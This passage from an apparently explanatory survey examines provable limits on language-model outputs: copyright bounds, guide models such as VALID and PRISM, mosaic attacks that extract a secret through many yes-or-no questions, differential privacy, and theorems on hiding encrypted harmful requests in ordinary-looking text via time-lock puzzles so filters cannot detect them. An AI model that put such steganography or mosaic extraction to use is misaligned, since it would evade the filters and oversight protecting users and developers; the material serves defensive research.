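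Even that might be acceptable for the access code. If the guide was never trained on the code and assigns it the probability of ten random tokens, the guide's probability of writing it somewhere in a 100-token reply is about 10⁻⁴³. With one attempt per prompt, the probability of producing a 100-token reply that contains the code is then at most about 10⁻¹³ for any prompt. For a million encodings of the code, each as unlikely as the original, the total would be at most about 10⁻⁷. The developer would still have to prove that the guide's probability is that low. This is easier than for L because the guide has no prompt, so the tree search for bounding one prompt's replies applies directly.

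The original copyright bound compares p with a safe model given the same prompt, so the limit on an output's probability depends on the prompt. If a user writes "print the following text" and pastes in a poem, the safe model prints the poem, so the bound allows p to print it too. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable because the user is responsible for the copying. Emde and colleagues instead compare p with a safe model that doesn't receive the prompt, so the limit on a given output's probability is the same for every prompt.

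They also limited the number of sampling attempts. The corresponding algorithm by Vyas and colleagues keeps sampling until a text passes. If only one text in a thousand passes for some prompt, the bound for that prompt is a thousand times weaker.

Another of their algorithms doesn't need a threshold. It splits the training data into two halves, with each work in only one of them, and trains a model on each half. The combined model gives every text the smaller of the two models' probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities of all texts add up to 1. If each model outputs a different memorised work half the time, and the two models otherwise behave alike, the combined model outputs neither work.

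The rescaling can also undo the protection. Suppose that after some prompt the first model always recites a work, and the second gives that work a probability of one in a billion. The work is then the only text that both models can produce, so the combined model always outputs it. The bound still holds, but it allows a probability of 1. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that this kind of failure can happen with a prompt that describes only the ideas in a work and quotes none of its words.

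### Stronger guides

A guide trained from scratch on a narrow set of documents knows little about language. *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRISM, a method that starts instead from Llama 3.2 1B, a small general model, and trains it to give high scores to permitted texts and low scores to forbidden ones. In one version the guide remains a language model, and training lowers its probability for forbidden texts directly. In another it becomes a classifier that gives each text a single score.

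They repeated the PubMedQA test with both versions and with VALID:

| Method | No cap | Cap of 10⁻⁵ | Cap of 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALID, original test | 73.4% | 66.7% | 47.7% |
| VALID, repeated test | 72.5% | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| PRISM, language model as guide | 72.5% | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| PRISM, classifier as guide | 72.5% | 72.4% | 72.4% |

VALID did far worse in the repeated test than in the original. A likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues used a wider range of forbidden texts, including real conversations with chatbots. The threshold depends on the forbidden text with the highest cap, so one text to which the guide assigns a high probability can force the system to reject many good answers. On another set of real conversations, VALID had to reject more than half of the permitted medical answers to give any cap below 1 for the whole set.

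The classifier's results look best, but its caps apply only to individual texts. The proof for a single text works with any positive score because it never uses the fact that the guide's probabilities add up to 1. Without that fact, nothing limits the total over a set of texts. If the classifier's scores for flagged texts are low enough, the system never releases those texts and is just an ordinary filter. Any filter that ignores the prompt provides a cap of zero on every text it flags and no cap on the forbidden texts it misses. This would explain why tightening the cap from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰ didn't worsen the classifier's results.

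The classifier's error rate is therefore more informative than its caps. Zhang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write 100 mathematics problems disguised as medical stories. The classifier caught all of them without rejecting any permitted answers, while VALID caught 86 and rejected 17% of the permitted answers. Zhang and colleagues also reversed the correct answers in PubMedQA and had the same model write convincing explanations for the resulting false answers. Given one true and one false answer, the classifier rated the false one as more suspicious 92% of the time, compared with 80% for VALID. This still leaves many false medical answers that no cap would stop.

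### Defining what is permitted

Both methods prove a cap for each forbidden text in a sample, but a new text may have a higher cap. After fixing k, a developer could draw 3,000 fresh forbidden texts. If all of them had caps below 10⁻¹⁰, then with 95% confidence, at most about one in a thousand texts from the same source would have a cap at or above that level. The texts need to be fresh because the developer chose k to make the earlier ones pass. The estimate also covers only texts from that source, and an attacker isn't limited to those.

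Because the guide scores a response without the prompt, it can give a high score to a bad answer that would suit a different question. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax assistant that answers "Once a year" when a user asks how often a tax report is due. The same answer gets the same score when the user asks how often to shower, though it is bad advice. Training L to repeat the question in its answer would help, since "You should shower once a year" is an unlikely sentence in tax advice.

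A general-purpose assistant has a more basic problem, because nearly every subject is permitted. Its guide would have to assign reasonable probability to chemistry, fiction and computer code, but very low probability to dangerous combinations of the same words. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar setup, using Llama 3.2 1B as a guide without extra training. Given one medical and one forbidden text, it rated the forbidden one as more suspicious only 29% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A good guide for a general assistant would need to be nearly as capable as the assistant and also distinguish harmful text from harmless text. A developer who could train such a model would have good reason to use it as the assistant.

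### Many permitted replies

A cap on each reply doesn't limit what a user can learn from several. The access code contains about 150 bits, since each of its ten tokens is one of 32,000. If the assistant knows the code and answers truthfully, a user can learn it by asking 150 yes-or-no questions. "Yes" and "No" are normal replies in customer support, so neither an exact-string filter nor a guide would block them. *LLM Censorship* calls attacks that combine permitted outputs into a forbidden one "mosaic prompting".

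Cohen proves a similar result for the copyright bound. For any k above zero, some model satisfies the bound on every prompt and still lets a user reconstruct its entire training set. For example, let the safe model answer every prompt with a fair coin flip, and let k be 0.1. The real model may then give one of the two answers with probability 0.536. If the more likely answer is always the true value of the bit the user asks about, repeating the question about 1,800 times reveals that bit with 99.9% reliability. The number of queries needed to reconstruct the whole training set grows only polynomially with its size.

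Protection against any number of questions has to apply to the model itself. Differential privacy is a training method that adds noise so that including or removing one document changes the probability of any resulting model by at most a factor of e^ε. The document can affect a user's conversation only through the model, so it changes the probability of any result of that conversation by at most the same factor. Suppose ε is 5 and the access code is random and appears in one training document. If a user would guess the code with probability 10⁻⁴⁵ from a model trained without that document, the probability with the document included is at most about 10⁻⁴³. This limit holds for any series of prompts, and even for someone who has the weights.

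Cohen uses this property to prove a copyright guarantee for users who don't set out to copy. The guarantee requires that no protected work, or anything derived from it, appears in more than one training document. The limit for the access code also weakens as more documents contain it. With ten documents, the factor becomes e⁵⁰ and the limit is still about 10⁻²³, but with a hundred the limit is above 1. The method therefore suits a rare secret much better than dangerous knowledge that thousands of documents contain. The noise also tends to reduce the model's accuracy.

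### Messages hidden in ordinary text

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, no efficient filter can recognise every harmful prompt or reply, assuming certain cryptographic problems are hard.

Their construction hides a harmful request in an innocent-looking prompt. Writing a varied text involves many arbitrary choices between words, and an attacker can let the bits of the encrypted request determine those choices. Encrypted bits look random, so the prompt looks like any other, but a model that knows the procedure can recover the bits and decrypt the request.

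The attacker and the model don't need to share a secret key, because the key is the solution to a time-lock puzzle, which takes a fixed amount of computation to solve but almost none to create. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed such a puzzle in 1996. The solver has to find the remainder when r^(2ᵗ) is divided by n, the product of two large primes. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to start with r and square t times in a row. If n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, that takes ten squarings. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can divide the exponent, 1,024, by 6 × 10 and use the remainder, 4, to get the answer, 2⁴ = 16.

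The attacker creates the puzzle and so knows the primes. The model has enough time to do the squarings, but a filter that runs much faster than the model does not, so the filter can't tell the prompt from an ordinary one. This theorem assumes that nobody can substantially speed up the squarings without the primes, even with many computers in parallel. Nobody has proved that assumption, but it has survived decades of use in cryptography.

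Two further theorems cover slower filters, including ones that run longer than the model. The first has the attacker and the model share a secret key, and assumes only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse). The second gives the model a published key and assumes that public-key encryption is secure. Both require a model that cooperates with the attacker.

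In all of these results, someone built the model to look for hidden messages and act on them. The constructions resemble the signature backdoors described earlier, and Shafi Goldwasser co-authored both papers. Ordinary training seems very unlikely to produce a model that silently solves time-lock puzzles. The prompts would also be long. With a typical 2,048-bit n, the puzzle alone takes about 4,000 bits, or about 2,000 tokens if the writer can encode two bits per token.

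Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their models are contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. Their theorems support the claim that no efficient filtering method works for every possible model, which is narrower than their conclusion that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. The limit on filtering matters most to someone who has to filter a model from a developer they don't trust. A developer who controlled the training has much less reason to expect a hidden decoder.

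The theorem about replies depends on an unusual definition of harm. The proof constructs a model whose replies contain hidden messages, and a "harmfulness oracle" that decodes each message and judges the reply by it. No efficient filter can separate these replies from harmless ones, even if it runs for longer than the model. But a reply does harm only if somebody decodes it, which takes exponential time in the main version of the proof. If decoding took less time, the threat would be more realistic, but the theorem would then apply only to faster filters.

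Rewording every prompt or reply before passing it on might destroy any message hidden in it. Ball and colleagues prove that rewording prompts also fails if a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words, can survive the rewording. They note that current methods cannot produce fully provable watermarks of this kind, so this defence has not been ruled out.

These results are consistent with the caps, which apply to particular texts regardless of meaning. But capping a text that looks permitted also restricts similar honest replies. A cooperating model that hides one bit per token could fit the entire access code in 150 tokens of ordinary customer support.
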